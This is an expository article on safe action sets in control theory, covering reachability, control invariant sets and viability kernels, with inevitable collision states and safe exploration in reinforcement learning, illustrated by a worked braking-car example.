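# Safe action sets defined by reachability

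## Why avoiding danger at the next step is not enough

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no braking or steering can now prevent a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to distinguish being unharmed from being safe, which everyday speech treats as the same. The driver's mistake came earlier, when the wall was further away and staying on the accelerator a moment longer did no immediate damage but removed the last chance to stop in time.

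Engineers who design control systems for aircraft, vehicles and robots therefore judge an action by whether it leaves some way of choosing all later actions that avoids disaster for good, whatever disturbances occur within stated bounds. The actions that pass this test in a given situation form its *safe action set*. Engineers compute this set, exactly or approximately, by reachability analysis, the study of which situations can lead to which others.

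### The basic terms

The *state* of a system is everything about it and its surroundings that matters for predicting what happens next. For a car near a wall, that includes speed as well as position. In an introductory tutorial from the University of Toronto, Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020) warn against thinking of states only as locations. They give the counterexample of a Rubik's cube, whose state is the arrangement of its colours, regardless of where the cube is.

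An *action* is whatever the agent (the person or program in control) chooses at a given moment, such as pressing the brake. A *disturbance* is any influence the agent does not choose: a gust of wind, ice under the tyres, another driver pulling out. The *dynamics* are the rule by which one state follows another, which one can write as

x' = f(x, a, w),

where x is the present state, a the action, w the disturbance and x' the state one step later. For a shopping trolley, f turns its present position and speed, the shopper's push and the wind into its position and speed a moment later. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, use the same form, with the letter u for the action, and fold errors in the engineer's model into w as well. A car whose brakes are slightly weaker than its designer believed then counts as a car under disturbance.

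Applying f repeatedly gives a *trajectory*, the sequence of states the system passes through. The trolley's trajectory is its route across the car park together with its speed at every point. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action based on the state, and most drivers' policies include braking when the light ahead is red. The *unsafe set* contains the states that the designer has declared must never occur. For a car these are collisions, and for a walking robot they might be the states in which it lies on the ground.

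Suppose a safety rule forbids only actions that lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The car approaching the wall can follow this rule until it reaches a state where every available action breaks it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a controller that only stays out of the unsafe set at each step may reach a point where it can no longer do so. A fixed margin does not solve the problem. Kuwajerwala and Chen give "stay at least two feet away from the walls" as an example of a policy, and the car in the opening example still complies with it. A wider margin fails in the same way at a higher speed. Checking ten steps ahead instead of one only postpones the problem, unless the last state checked is one from which the car can continue without harm.

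### Forward and backward reachable sets

A *forward reachable set* contains all the states a system can get to from given starting states. A *backward reachable set* contains all the states from which the system can get to a given target. For example, the places a traveller could reach by train by noon form a forward reachable set, and the towns from which she could still catch a noon flight form a backward reachable set.

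In safety analysis the target is the unsafe set, and saying that a state "can" reach it may mean under some choice of controls or under every choice. Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, uses the example of an object that drifts to the right at constant speed while the agent controls only its motion up and down, at up to the same speed. The object is like a boat on a current that carries it towards a pier standing across part of the river. The positions the boat can reach from any one starting point form a fan that opens downstream. The positions from which *some* steering would bring it into the pier form another fan, which opens upstream from the pier, but most boats in this fan can avoid the pier by steering away. The positions from which *every* steering ends in a collision fill a much smaller triangle, with its base along the upstream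 face of the pier and its tip pointing upstream. A boat inside the triangle is too near the pier, and too near the pier's middle, to get round either end.

Which of the two backward sets matters depends on whether the agent can steer. If the rudder has gone and eddies push the boat about, the large fan is the dangerous region, and Mitchell shows that forward and backward analysis then give the same result. If the agent steers, the triangle is the dangerous region, and only the backward calculation finds it reliably. The forward counterpart takes a whole stretch of starting positions, gives every boat the same steering, and looks for the points downstream that at least one boat passes under every choice of that steering. Those points can overlap the pier even though each boat has its own way round, or miss it even though some boats are bound to hit it. This happens because the forward calculation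 fixes the shared steering before picking out a boat, whereas a real helmsman knows where the boat is before choosing how to steer.

Many authors use "reachable set" for the states a system can reach at one exact time, and "reachable tube" for the states it can reach at any time within a period. Safety requires the tube because, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains, the concern is whether the system can enter an unsafe state at any point up to the horizon, not just at its end. For example, a boat that is clear of a pier at noon may have hit it five minutes earlier.

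Most real systems have an agent and disturbances acting at once, so *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the backward reachable tube of a failure set as the states from which some worst-case disturbance causes failure whatever the controller does. On the river, a crosswind that may blow against the steering makes the triangle longer. If the crosswind can always cancel the steering completely, it can make any boat directly upstream of the pier hit it, however far away the boat starts.

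### Allowed states and safe states

An *allowed state* is any state outside the unsafe set. A *safe state* is an allowed state from which the agent can avoid the unsafe set forever. Mitchell (2007), in a set of lecture slides, calls allowed states that are not safe "doomed". In a doomed state, the agent is still outside the unsafe set but cannot avoid entering it eventually. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. The wingman may be just outside that distance but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend out of the way. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has stumbled and cannot recover but has not yet reached the floor.

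Terminology in this area is inconsistent, as Eisele and colleagues note. They call every state outside the unsafe set "safe" and use "viable" for states from which the system can stay out of that set, but others call the viable states "safe". Roboticists often name the complement of the viable states instead, calling them inevitable collision states. Under any of these names, a state is ruled out only if every path from it fails, so one collision-free path is enough to show that the state is acceptable. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) makes this point for aircraft flying among mountains.

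A designer can usually specify the unsafe set easily, but the safe states depend on the dynamics and on how much the available actions can do. Kuwajerwala and Chen ask how many of the states before a crash should count as unsafe. No fixed number works, because the count should include every state after the last one from which the crash could still be avoided. How far that state is from the crash depends largely on momentum, delay and irreversibility.

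Momentum gives the simplest example. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) considers a particle moving along a line towards an obstacle, with a limit on how hard it can brake. When the particle is at rest, the only states from which it cannot avoid a collision are those already inside the obstacle. As its speed rises, this region extends in front of the obstacle by the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed. The region grows only on that side, because a particle that has passed the obstacle and is moving away is safe at any speed. In systems without drift, which stay put unless something drives them, every allowed state is safe, so avoiding danger at the next step would be enough, but few vehicles are like that.

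Delay has a similar effect, since the state keeps changing before the agent responds. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned of the altitude, and the instructor called three times over the radio from another aircraft. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that moment the dive was evidently still a safe state for a computer that acts at once, but it may well not have been for a pilot who needed several more seconds to come round, even in the same aircraft at the same height and speed.

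An action that cannot be undone can make a later collision unavoidable even where speed is not the main problem. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors and may be unable to leave or to stay aloft inside. If so, a crash is inevitable from every state inside the cave, however much clear air is ahead, and from every state outside from which the aeroplane cannot avoid flying in. Eisele and colleagues describe a car on a slope too steep for its engine to climb back up, where it will crash further down. Being stuck does not by itself make a collision inevitable. A car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley can still stop and stay there, and LaValle does not count this as an inevitable collision.

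### Two familiar alternatives

One alternative is to penalise harm in the objective, the score that the agent's policy is supposed to maximise. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, often does this by subtracting a fixed number of points for each failure. Massiani and colleagues consider deterministic systems in which failure, once unavoidable, happens within some bounded time. They prove that a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe wherever safety is possible, and that raising the penalty further does not reduce performance on the original task.

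The theorem leaves the designer to find a large enough penalty. The smallest sufficient penalty depends on the rewards, the time between the fatal mistake and the failure, and how heavily the objective discounts the future, and Massiani and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to compute. It grows exponentially with the time to failure, relative to the horizon over which future rewards still count. A short-sighted agent may need an enormous penalty because it heavily discounts a punishment that arrives long after the mistake. But a huge penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems during training. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, so the agent can still fail while it is learning.

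Penalties also work poorly when the designer tolerates a small risk of failure. Massiani and colleagues construct a case with two actions, where one is harmless but earns no reward and the other earns a reward but leads to failure. A designer who accepts a small probability of failure wants the agent to mix the two in a certain proportion. Only one size of penalty makes that mixture optimal, and at that size every other mixture scores equally well, including always choosing the action that leads to failure. The designer can instead set an explicit limit on expected harm, but Schoellig and colleagues note that this replaces a strict guarantee with one about averages or probabilities. Average harm can be low even if the agent occasionally takes an action that makes failure unavoidable.

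The other alternative is to forbid a fixed list of actions. Anyone can read such a list, a machine can check it instantly, and it may be enough for actions that are harmful in every circumstance. But the safety of most actions depends on the state. Accelerating is harmless on an empty road but can be fatal near a wall, and a list strict enough to prevent the crash would also keep the car from ever joining a motorway. No action is a reliably safe fallback, not even stopping. Kuwajerwala and Chen point out that a stationary car may be in an unsafe state if it blocks another vehicle's path in a crowded intersection, and there the car may have to accelerate to get out. A list that changed with the state, and allowed an action exactly when a safe continuation followed it, would fix this problem, but that list would be the safe action set itself.

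## States from which safety can be maintained indefinitely

A designer needs to know which states are safe before listing the actions permitted in each one. The definition of a safe state is hard to apply directly because it would require following every possible trajectory forever. Control engineers instead look for a set of states that the system can always stay inside, which they can check one step at a time.

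### Control invariant sets

Without disturbances, the dynamics are simply x' = f(x, a). A set C of allowed states is *control invariant* if, for every state x in C, at least one available action a makes f(x, a) another state in C. After that action the system is in C again, where some further action keeps it in C, and so on without end. Every state in a control invariant set is therefore safe. (When disturbances act as well, the action must keep the system in C whatever they do.)

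For a car on level ground, the states with speed zero form a control invariant set, because the driver can leave the brake on. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but if it can hold a level turn, the states along the circle it flies also form a control invariant set.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish control invariance from *forward invariance*. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside under the controller already in use, so two drivers of the same car on the same road may have different forward invariant sets. Control invariance requires only that some controller could keep the system inside the set, within the limits of the brakes and steering.

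A set of safe states need not be control invariant. For example, a car is safe in every state where it is at least 50 metres from a wall and moving towards it at walking pace or slower. But a car that is moving and exactly 50 metres away will be slightly closer a moment later, however hard the driver brakes, so it leaves this set even though it is still safe. An engineer who wants to find every safe state therefore needs a larger set that includes these later states.

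A largest control invariant set always exists, though it may be empty. If C and D are both control invariant, so is their union, because any state in the union belongs to C or D, and the action that keeps the system in that set also keeps it in the union. The same argument works for infinitely many sets, so the union of all control invariant sets is itself control invariant and contains all the others. This union is the *maximal safe set*. *A novel algorithmic approach to obtaining maneuverable control-invariant sets* (Solanki, Van Beers and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way for a given time horizon and calls it the control invariant kernel. In viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within constraints, it is called the *viability kernel*.

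The intersection of two control invariant sets, however, may not be control invariant. Suppose an aeroplane can circle to the left or to the right, and the two circles touch at one point, where the aeroplane has the same heading on both. Each circle is control invariant, but their intersection is a single state in which the aeroplane cannot remain.

The maximal safe set also contains every safe state. If x is safe, some safe continuation starts from it. The states along that trajectory form a control invariant set, because from each of them an available action leads to the next. So x belongs to the union of all control invariant sets, which is the maximal safe set.

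### Finding the maximal safe set by deletion

The existence proof does not say how to find the set, since nobody can list all the control invariant sets and merge them. A simple procedure works from the other end. Start with all the allowed states and call this collection K₀. In each round, delete every state from which no action leads to a state that still remains:

Kₙ₊₁ = { x in Kₙ : f(x, a) is in Kₙ for some action a }.

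Stop when a round deletes nothing.

After n rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay out of the unsafe set for at least n more steps. From any deleted state, every choice of actions leads into the unsafe set within n steps. The procedure is therefore a backward reachability calculation, like the one that identifies the triangle upstream of the pier where boats can no longer avoid a collision.

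If the procedure stops, the remaining set is control invariant, because each state in it has an action leading to a state in the set. The procedure also never deletes a member of the maximal safe set. All of these members are present at the start, and as long as they are, each has an action leading to a member and so passes the test. The remaining set therefore contains the maximal safe set, and since no larger control invariant set exists, the two are the same.

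With finitely many allowed states, the procedure must stop, because every round before the last deletes at least one of them.

### A worked example: the braking car

A car is at a whole-number distance d from a wall and moves towards it at a speed v of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. At each step, the driver changes the speed by a = −1, 0 or +1, except that a car at speed 4 cannot go faster. The new speed is v' = max(0, v + a) and the new distance is d' = d − v'. The car crashes if d' is negative. At distance 0, it touches the wall harmlessly.

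At any given speed, extra distance can only help. The remaining states therefore need only one number per speed: the least distance at which the car still passes the test. Braking is also the only action that needs checking, because it leaves the car both slower and further from the wall than the alternatives do. A car at speed v that brakes covers v − 1 and then needs whatever distance the previous round required at speed v − 1. So, for speeds of 1 and above,

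new least distance at v = (v − 1) + old least distance at (v − 1).

At speed 0, the least distance is always 0. Starting from zero at every speed gives these values:

| Speed | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The first round deletes the states from which the car crashes at the next step. At speed 4, for example, the car covers at least 3 even if it brakes, so this round deletes distances 0, 1 and 2. The second round deletes distances 3 and 4 at speed 4. A car that brakes from distance 3 reaches the wall at speed 3, a state the first round deleted. The third round deletes a single state, distance 5 at speed 4. Even the hardest possible braking takes the car to distance 2 at speed 3, then to distance 0 at speed 2, and then into the wall.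 A fourth round deletes no states.

The shortest safe distance at speed v is (v − 1) + (v − 2) + ... + 1, or v(v − 1)/2. It grows roughly with the square of the speed, as real stopping distances do. A car at speed 4 and distance 6 can stop at the wall, with its distance falling to 3, then 1, then 0.

Ten states are allowed but not safe: one at speed 2, three at speed 3 and six at speed 4. A driver who looked only two steps ahead would mistake one of them, distance 5 at speed 4, for a safe state. Looking three steps ahead is enough for this car, but a car with a top speed of 10 would need nine.

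### When there are infinitely many states

If the road is endless, the braking car has infinitely many allowed states, but the procedure still finishes because it deletes only ten of them. For other systems, it may never finish. Consider a ball near the top of a hill, whose position x, measured in metres from the top, doubles every second if nobody pushes it. Each second, the agent can shift the ball by up to one metre either way, so its position one second later is x' = 2x + a, with a between −1 and 1. The ball must stay within 2 metres of the top.

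To be within 2 metres after one step, the ball must start within 1.5 metres, since 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2. For two steps it must start within 1.25 metres, for three within 1.125, and so on. The true limit is 1 metre, where a full push exactly cancels the drift, but no finite number of rounds of this calculation reaches it. Stopping after three rounds would mean accepting a ball at 1.1 metres, which moves to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and then 2.6 metres even with a full push at every step. Stopping early errs on the dangerous side because the remaining set always contains the whole maximal safe set and usually also some states from which failure is unavoidable.

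Unlike in the ball example, the remaining sets may not even close in on the right answer. Suppose a caver must enter a cave at the next step and may take any whole number of candles. She burns one candle per step and cannot get more, and the unsafe state is being in the dark. The first round deletes the state in which she has one candle left, the second deletes the state with two, and so on. No round deletes the state at the entrance, because she can take enough candles to last any given number of steps. But she cannot stay safe indefinitely from there either, because however many candles she takes, they will eventually run out.

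Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, found the same behaviour in a system whose state is a single number. In one version of his example, no state is safe, yet some states are never deleted. He explains that these are the states from which the agent can stay in the region for any number of steps fixed in advance, using a policy that may depend on that number. The caver's policy also depends on the number of steps.

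Bertsekas also gives a condition under which the states that remain after every round are exactly the maximal safe set. Each round has a set of pairs, each made up of a remaining state and an action that keeps the system among the remaining states. The condition is that, from some round onwards, this set is always non-empty and *compact*, which in ordinary coordinates means closed and bounded. This holds, for example, if the allowed states and the available actions both form closed and bounded sets, the dynamics are continuous, and some states remain after every round.

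Compactness works because a surviving state has, for every n, some action that maintains safety for n steps. As n grows, these actions accumulate around at least one limiting action, which maintains safety forever. The caver's choices have no such limit because the number of candles is unbounded. If she could carry at most twenty, the twenty-first round would delete the entrance.

Even under Bertsekas's condition, the procedure may need infinitely many rounds, as it does for the ball. The condition guarantees only that, for any chosen distance, all remaining states are within that distance of the maximal safe set after finitely many rounds. The procedure always finishes when a computer represents states and actions by finite lists. The result is exact for the listed states but may be wrong for the continuous system they stand for.

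### From Nagumo to set invariance in control

Mathematicians studied sets that a system never leaves before engineers asked how to steer a system to keep it inside one. Nagumo (1942) gave the first exact test of whether a solution can stay in a set, for differential equations of the form dx/dt = f(x), in which no agent chooses actions. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) states the theorem in modern terms. At least one solution starting at each point of a closed set K stays in K, at least for a while, if and only if the velocity f(x) is tangent to K at every point x of K.

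"Tangent" here has a broader meaning than in school geometry, one that also covers sets with corners. A velocity is tangent to K at x if, for some arbitrarily short times h, moving at that velocity for time h takes the system from x to a point whose distance from K is small compared with h. Every velocity is tangent at points in the interior of K, so only the boundary matters. For a disc, the condition is that no velocity on the rim points outwards.

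Nagumo's theorem makes it possible to decide whether a system stays in a set without solving its differential equation, which often can't be solved. Others later found the same condition independently, and the theory is still growing. For instance, *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (Livesay, 2025) treats a different notion of tangency.

Aubin calls a set *viable* if, from every starting point in it, at least one solution stays in the set, and *invariant* if every solution does. The two properties coincide when each starting point has only one solution, but some equations have several. Under dx/dt = 2√x, for example, a state that starts at x = 0 can stay there forever or grow as t². The set containing only 0 is therefore viable but not invariant.

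When an agent can choose among several velocities, *Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1991) requires at least one of them, rather than every one, to be tangent to the set at each point. This is the continuous-time counterpart of having at least one action that keeps the system inside the set. In discrete time, checking only the boundary is not enough, because the system can jump out from well inside the set.

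Bertsekas allowed for disturbances and added feedback control, in which the agent sees the current state before choosing each action. He and others had already studied whether a controller could keep a system within bounds for a finite number of steps. He extended the question to infinite time and studied the deletion procedure described above. A set is control invariant exactly when one round of the procedure leaves it unchanged, that is, when it is a *fixed point*. He called such a set "strongly reachable", which now sounds odd because the agent is trying to stay in the set rather than reach it.

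Bertsekas also proved that if any policy, including one that changes over time, can keep the system in the region forever, then a policy that depends only on the present state can do so too. For linear systems, he gave a practical method for finding control invariant ellipsoids, which works if some linear controller can stabilise the system and the available controls are strong enough compared with the disturbances. Such an ellipsoid may be much smaller than the maximal safe set, but every state in it is safe, whereas stopping the deletion procedure early can leave behind states from which safety cannot be maintained.

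Aubin's viability theory began in the 1970s as a way to address different problems, mainly in economics and biology. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) contrasts it with optimal control, which assumes a decision maker who knows enough about the future to score every trajectory and choose the best one at the outset. Nobody has that knowledge in an economy. Viability theory only requires the trajectory to meet constraints at every moment, and it assigns each state a set of suitable controls, often more than one. Aubin's example is a market in which total consumption must not exceed the available goods and prices are the controls. He reports that if consumers never spend more than they earn, some path of prices keeps consumption within that limit.

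Aubin describes a system that can keep its current control until it reaches the boundary of the permitted region, where it may have to switch to another. For a car approaching a wall, this works only if the region is the maximal safe set. If the region is instead the set of all allowed states, the car is already touching the wall when it reaches the boundary, and braking may no longer help.

The viability kernel can have a complicated shape even when the dynamics are simple. *Viability Theory: New Directions* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) uses a viability kernel algorithm for discrete-time systems to compute Julia sets, a family of fractals. A filled-in Julia set consists of the points in the plane that never escape to infinity under a repeated rule, such as squaring a complex number and adding a constant. It is the viability kernel of a system with no choice of actions, when the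 allowed states form a large enough disc.

By the late 1990s, the subject was established enough for a survey in *Automatica*, a leading control journal. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) relates invariant sets to stability, constrained control and controller design. It also became a standard reference for Nagumo's theorem and its many rediscoveries.

### Inevitable collision states

When the unsafe set consists of collisions, the states outside the maximal safe set are what robotics calls inevitable collision states. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* defines them formally. They include the states in which the robot has already collided. The rest are the allowed states that the deletion procedure removes, and the braking car has ten of these.

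Fraichard and Asama's definition covers both fixed and moving obstacles. When obstacles move, the state must include their motion. A robot can then be in an inevitable collision state while standing still, for example if a trolley is rolling towards it too fast for the robot to get out of the way.

Daniel Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011), in *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles*, point out that a robot cannot find all its inevitable collision states by computing them for each obstacle separately and combining the results. Suppose a car can avoid one obstacle only by swerving left and another only by swerving right. Neither obstacle alone makes a collision inevitable, but the two together do. The states that are safe with respect to each obstacle considered separately form an intersection of control invariant sets, which need not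 be control invariant, as with the two circling aeroplane routes. With the older methods, the robot therefore has to repeat the whole calculation when it detects a new object. Althoff, Brand and colleagues modified the calculation so that the robot can account for obstacles one at a time.

A robot also usually has a continuous range of actions, so a program that tries only a sample of them may miss the one that would have prevented a collision and wrongly label a safe state as one where collision is inevitable. This mistake needlessly restricts where the robot can go, but does not endanger it. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, avoid sampling by enlarging the obstacles in the state space, and demonstrate the method for static environments.

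*Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations of the inevitable collision states are either too cautious or fail to guarantee safety, and it adapts an algorithm for viability kernels instead. The method handles a difficult static scene and extends to moving surroundings, but there it guarantees indefinite safety in only two special cases, partly because a robot rarely knows how everything around it will move. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff describe the same problem in traffic and compute "invariably safe sets" that exclude inevitable collision states under stated assumptions about other road users.

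### Stability, goals and freedom of movement

A control invariant set guarantees only that the agent can stay inside it. *Stability* is a different property that describes what happens near a chosen resting point. Roughly, a system is stable if a small push leaves it near that point, and asymptotically stable if it also eventually returns there. Schoellig and colleagues treat stability and constraint satisfaction as separate guarantees.

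A system can have either safety or stability without the other. An aeroplane that circles forever at a safe height stays in a control invariant set but never settles. A lift that always comes to rest at the right floor is stable, but it may hit the roof of the shaft if it overshoots on the way to the top floor. Bertsekas noted that his formulation treats large and small deviations alike as long as the state remains in the permitted region, and that this may be undesirable. But several policies can often keep the state in that region, so a designer can choose one that also has other useful properties. For his linear systems, a single policy both keeps the state in the ellipsoid and makes the system asymptotically stable.

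An agent can be safe and still be unable to reach its destination. Aubin uses the term *capture basin* for the states from which a system can reach a target in finite time, and this set can differ greatly from the viability kernel. Suppose the braking car has to stop at distance 5 from the wall. At distance 8 and speed 4, it is safe, since it needs only 6 to avoid a crash. But to stop at distance 5 from that speed, it would have needed a distance of at least 11, and because it cannot reverse, it can no longer reach the target.

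An agent may be unable to move freely within the maximal safe set. The same car, for example, can only move closer to the wall or stay where it is, so it can go from distance 10 to distance 2 but never back. Solanki and colleagues therefore look for a smaller control invariant set, which they call the *maneuver set*, in which a vehicle can get from any state to any other within a given time.

Solanki and colleagues begin with a chosen set L of states. They keep every state that the vehicle can reach from L and from which it can also reach L. From any of these states, the vehicle should be able to return to L and then reach any other, within twice the time allowed for travel to or from L. Some of the routes may leave the set, so they then remove every state from which the vehicle could be forced out. They illustrate the method with a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that moves forwards and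 has a limited turning circle.

The proof that the two legs join up has a gap. Solanki and colleagues count a state as reachable from L if the vehicle can get to it from at least one member of L. If L has several members, the vehicle may return to one of them when its next destination is reachable only from another. Using a single state for L fixes this, but the proof would still need to show that the outward leg stays inside the maneuver set.

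## Which actions count as safe

The maximal safe set sorts states, whereas an agent has to choose among actions. An action is only as good as the state it leads to. If S* stands for the maximal safe set, the *safe action set* at a state x contains exactly the actions whose next state lies in S*:

A*(x) = { a : f(x, a) is in S* }.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe if every next state it could lead to under disturbances lies in the safe set. Without disturbances, each action has only one next state, which keeps the proofs short.

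Equivalently, an action is safe if a safe continuation exists after it, meaning some way of choosing all later actions that avoids the unsafe set forever. If f(x, a) is in S*, a safe continuation starts there, because S* is control invariant and every state in a control invariant set is safe. Conversely, if a safe continuation exists after a, then f(x, a) is a safe state. S* contains every safe state, so a is in A*(x).

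Once an engineer has computed S*, for example by the deletion procedure, they can judge whether an action is safe by predicting only the next state. Often the engineer knows only some smaller control invariant set C. An action that leads into C is still safe, because every state in C is safe, but an action that leads outside C may be safe too.

### The braking car's choices

Suppose the braking car is at distance 6 from the wall and moving at speed 3. The driver has three options:

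| Action | Next distance | Next speed | Distance needed at that speed | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 4 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Hold speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Accelerate | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |

Accelerating does not cause a crash at this step, because the car is still 2 units from the wall. But even if the driver then brakes, the car needs 3 more units to stop, so it will hit the wall.

The safe action set changes with the state. At speed 3, all three actions are safe at distances of 10 or more. From 6 to 9, only braking and holding speed are safe. From 3 to 5, only braking is safe, and below 3 no action is.

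A cautious engineer might replace the exact distances with the simple rule that the distance must be at least the square of the speed. The states that satisfy this rule form a control invariant set, because a car that satisfies the rule still satisfies it after braking. At distance 6 and speed 3, the rule allows braking, which leads to distance 4 at speed 2. Holding speed is also safe, but the rule excludes it because it leads to distance 3 at speed 3, where the rule requires a distance of at least 9.

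### Repeating the check at every step

An agent that starts in a safe state and takes only actions from the safe action set always has at least one such action available and never enters the unsafe set. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The agent starts in S*, because S* contains every safe state. Suppose it is still in S* after n steps. Since S* is control invariant, at least one action leads to a state in S*, so the safe action set is not empty. Every action in that set leads to a state in S* by definition, so the agent is still in S* after n + 1 steps. Every state in S* is allowed, so the agent never enters the unsafe set.

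This argument holds however the agent picks among the safe actions, even if it picks at random, follows a policy it is still learning, or tries to crash.

The argument depends on checking every step, because a safe continuation may exist without the agent taking it. At distance 6 and speed 3, holding speed passes the check because the driver can then brake three times and stop at the wall. If nobody checks the next action and the driver holds speed again, the car reaches distance 0 at speed 3 and crashes. Instead of checking again, the agent can carry out a safe continuation it has already found, which is the idea behind stored fallback plans.

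In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) give a similar induction for learning programs whose runs may end after a fixed number of steps. They note that no safe action need exist in the last state of such a run. On the braking car's final step, accelerating to distance 2 at speed 4 would count as safe, because the run ends before the crash. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) makes this dependence on the number of steps left explicit by computing a separate safe action set for each stage. Membership in a stage's set certifies, up to a chosen probability, that an acceptable continuation exists over the remaining steps. Judging safety only over those steps is reasonable if the system really does stop at the end, but for most cars the danger of a crash continues after the last step.

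### Fatal, supercritical and critical actions

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) proposed an early classification of this kind for programs that learn to run industrial plants. They call a step *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold that marks damage. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal step from there on, and an action is supercritical if it may lead to such a state. In a *critical* state, the agent can still avoid damage for good, but at least one action is fatal or supercritical. A critical action may lead to a critical state but to nothing worse. They call an action *safe* only if it is none of these.

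The actions that Hans and colleagues call safe are therefore only part of A*(x), which also includes the critical ones. At distance 6 and speed 3, accelerating is supercritical, while braking and holding speed are critical, because the driver could still make a crash unavoidable by accelerating at the next step. If the driver brakes twice, the car is at distance 3 and speed 1. No single action from there makes a crash unavoidable, so Hans and colleagues would call that state safe. They want this extra margin because a learning program chooses some actions at random and must estimate from data which ones are dangerous. In a critical state, one wrong estimate may cause damage.

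Hans and colleagues tried the scheme on a simulated gas turbine whose combustion chamber hums when the turbine runs hard. At each step the program may raise or lower the fuel level by 0.05 or leave it alone. Above a level of 0.5 the humming grows from one step to the next, and too much of it damages the turbine. They note that many states that look safe from their current reward are supercritical. For example, at a fuel level of 0.95 and a humming of 1, their equations give a reward of 3.58, close to the maximum of 3.61 and well above the damage threshold of −1. Even if the program then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming passes 10 on the fifth step and the reward drops to about −2. No other sequence of fuel levels avoids the damage.

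### Four ideas that differ from it

An action that leads to a harmless next state can still make a later failure unavoidable, as the car two feet from a wall showed. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this gap between being safe now and being able to stay safe as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The two are easy to confuse in the definition by Walter and colleagues. They first describe the safe states as those that fulfil all safety specifications, which on its own would include every allowed state. With the braking car, the formula would then approve accelerating at distance 6. They rule this out only by also assuming that, from every state in the safe set, some sequence of actions keeps the system in that set.

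An action belongs to the safe action set if the agent can still avoid failure after taking it. The agent repeats this check before each later action, which stops it from choosing one that would make failure unavoidable. A stricter definition would require an action to be safe whatever the agent does afterwards. For the braking car, no action in any state meets that requirement, because even a driver who is stationary 100 units away can still drive into the wall. An agent that needed such a guarantee before moving would never move.

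**Safety under the present policy.** *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a check that requires the present step and all later steps up to some horizon to be safe if the controller keeps its present policy. A driver who always holds speed fails this check at distance 6 and speed 3, although holding speed for one step is a safe action. If the horizon is infinite, every action that passes the check is also a safe action, because continuing with the present policy avoids the unsafe set forever.

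Checking what happens under the current policy shows whether the controller needs correcting, and checking the maximal safe set shows whether a correction would still come in time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair* calls the states outside the maximal safe set the losing set, because no repair to the controller's action there can keep the system safe indefinitely. The safe action set does not depend on the policy, but a result about the current policy no longer applies once the policy changes, as it does constantly in a program that is still learning.

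*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to get back to a home state. A policy is safe if, when it is interrupted at a random moment, some return policy would bring the agent home with at least a chosen probability. One of the paper's examples is a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift. If nothing in the valley can hurt her, skiing down is a safe action in the sense of A*(x), but it fails this test. The braking car fails it at every step forward because it cannot reverse. A robot that scrapes a person's leg and then drives home keeps its ability to return but still does harm.

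*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) requires both properties of a rover exploring an unknown map. Every state the rover visits must satisfy the safety constraint, and it must have a route back through other states that do. The rover starts in a set of states where it can travel safely between any two, so a safe route back guarantees that it can continue safely, even if it knows nothing about the ground further ahead. This requirement is stricter than safety needs, because it rules out a ledge where the rover could stay unharmed forever but could not leave.

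Moldovan and Abbeel also object to defining safety by states or actions. In their small example, two policies start with the same action. One keeps the probability of a safe return at 0.8, and the other is certain to end in an inescapable state. They conclude that only whole policies can be safe or unsafe.

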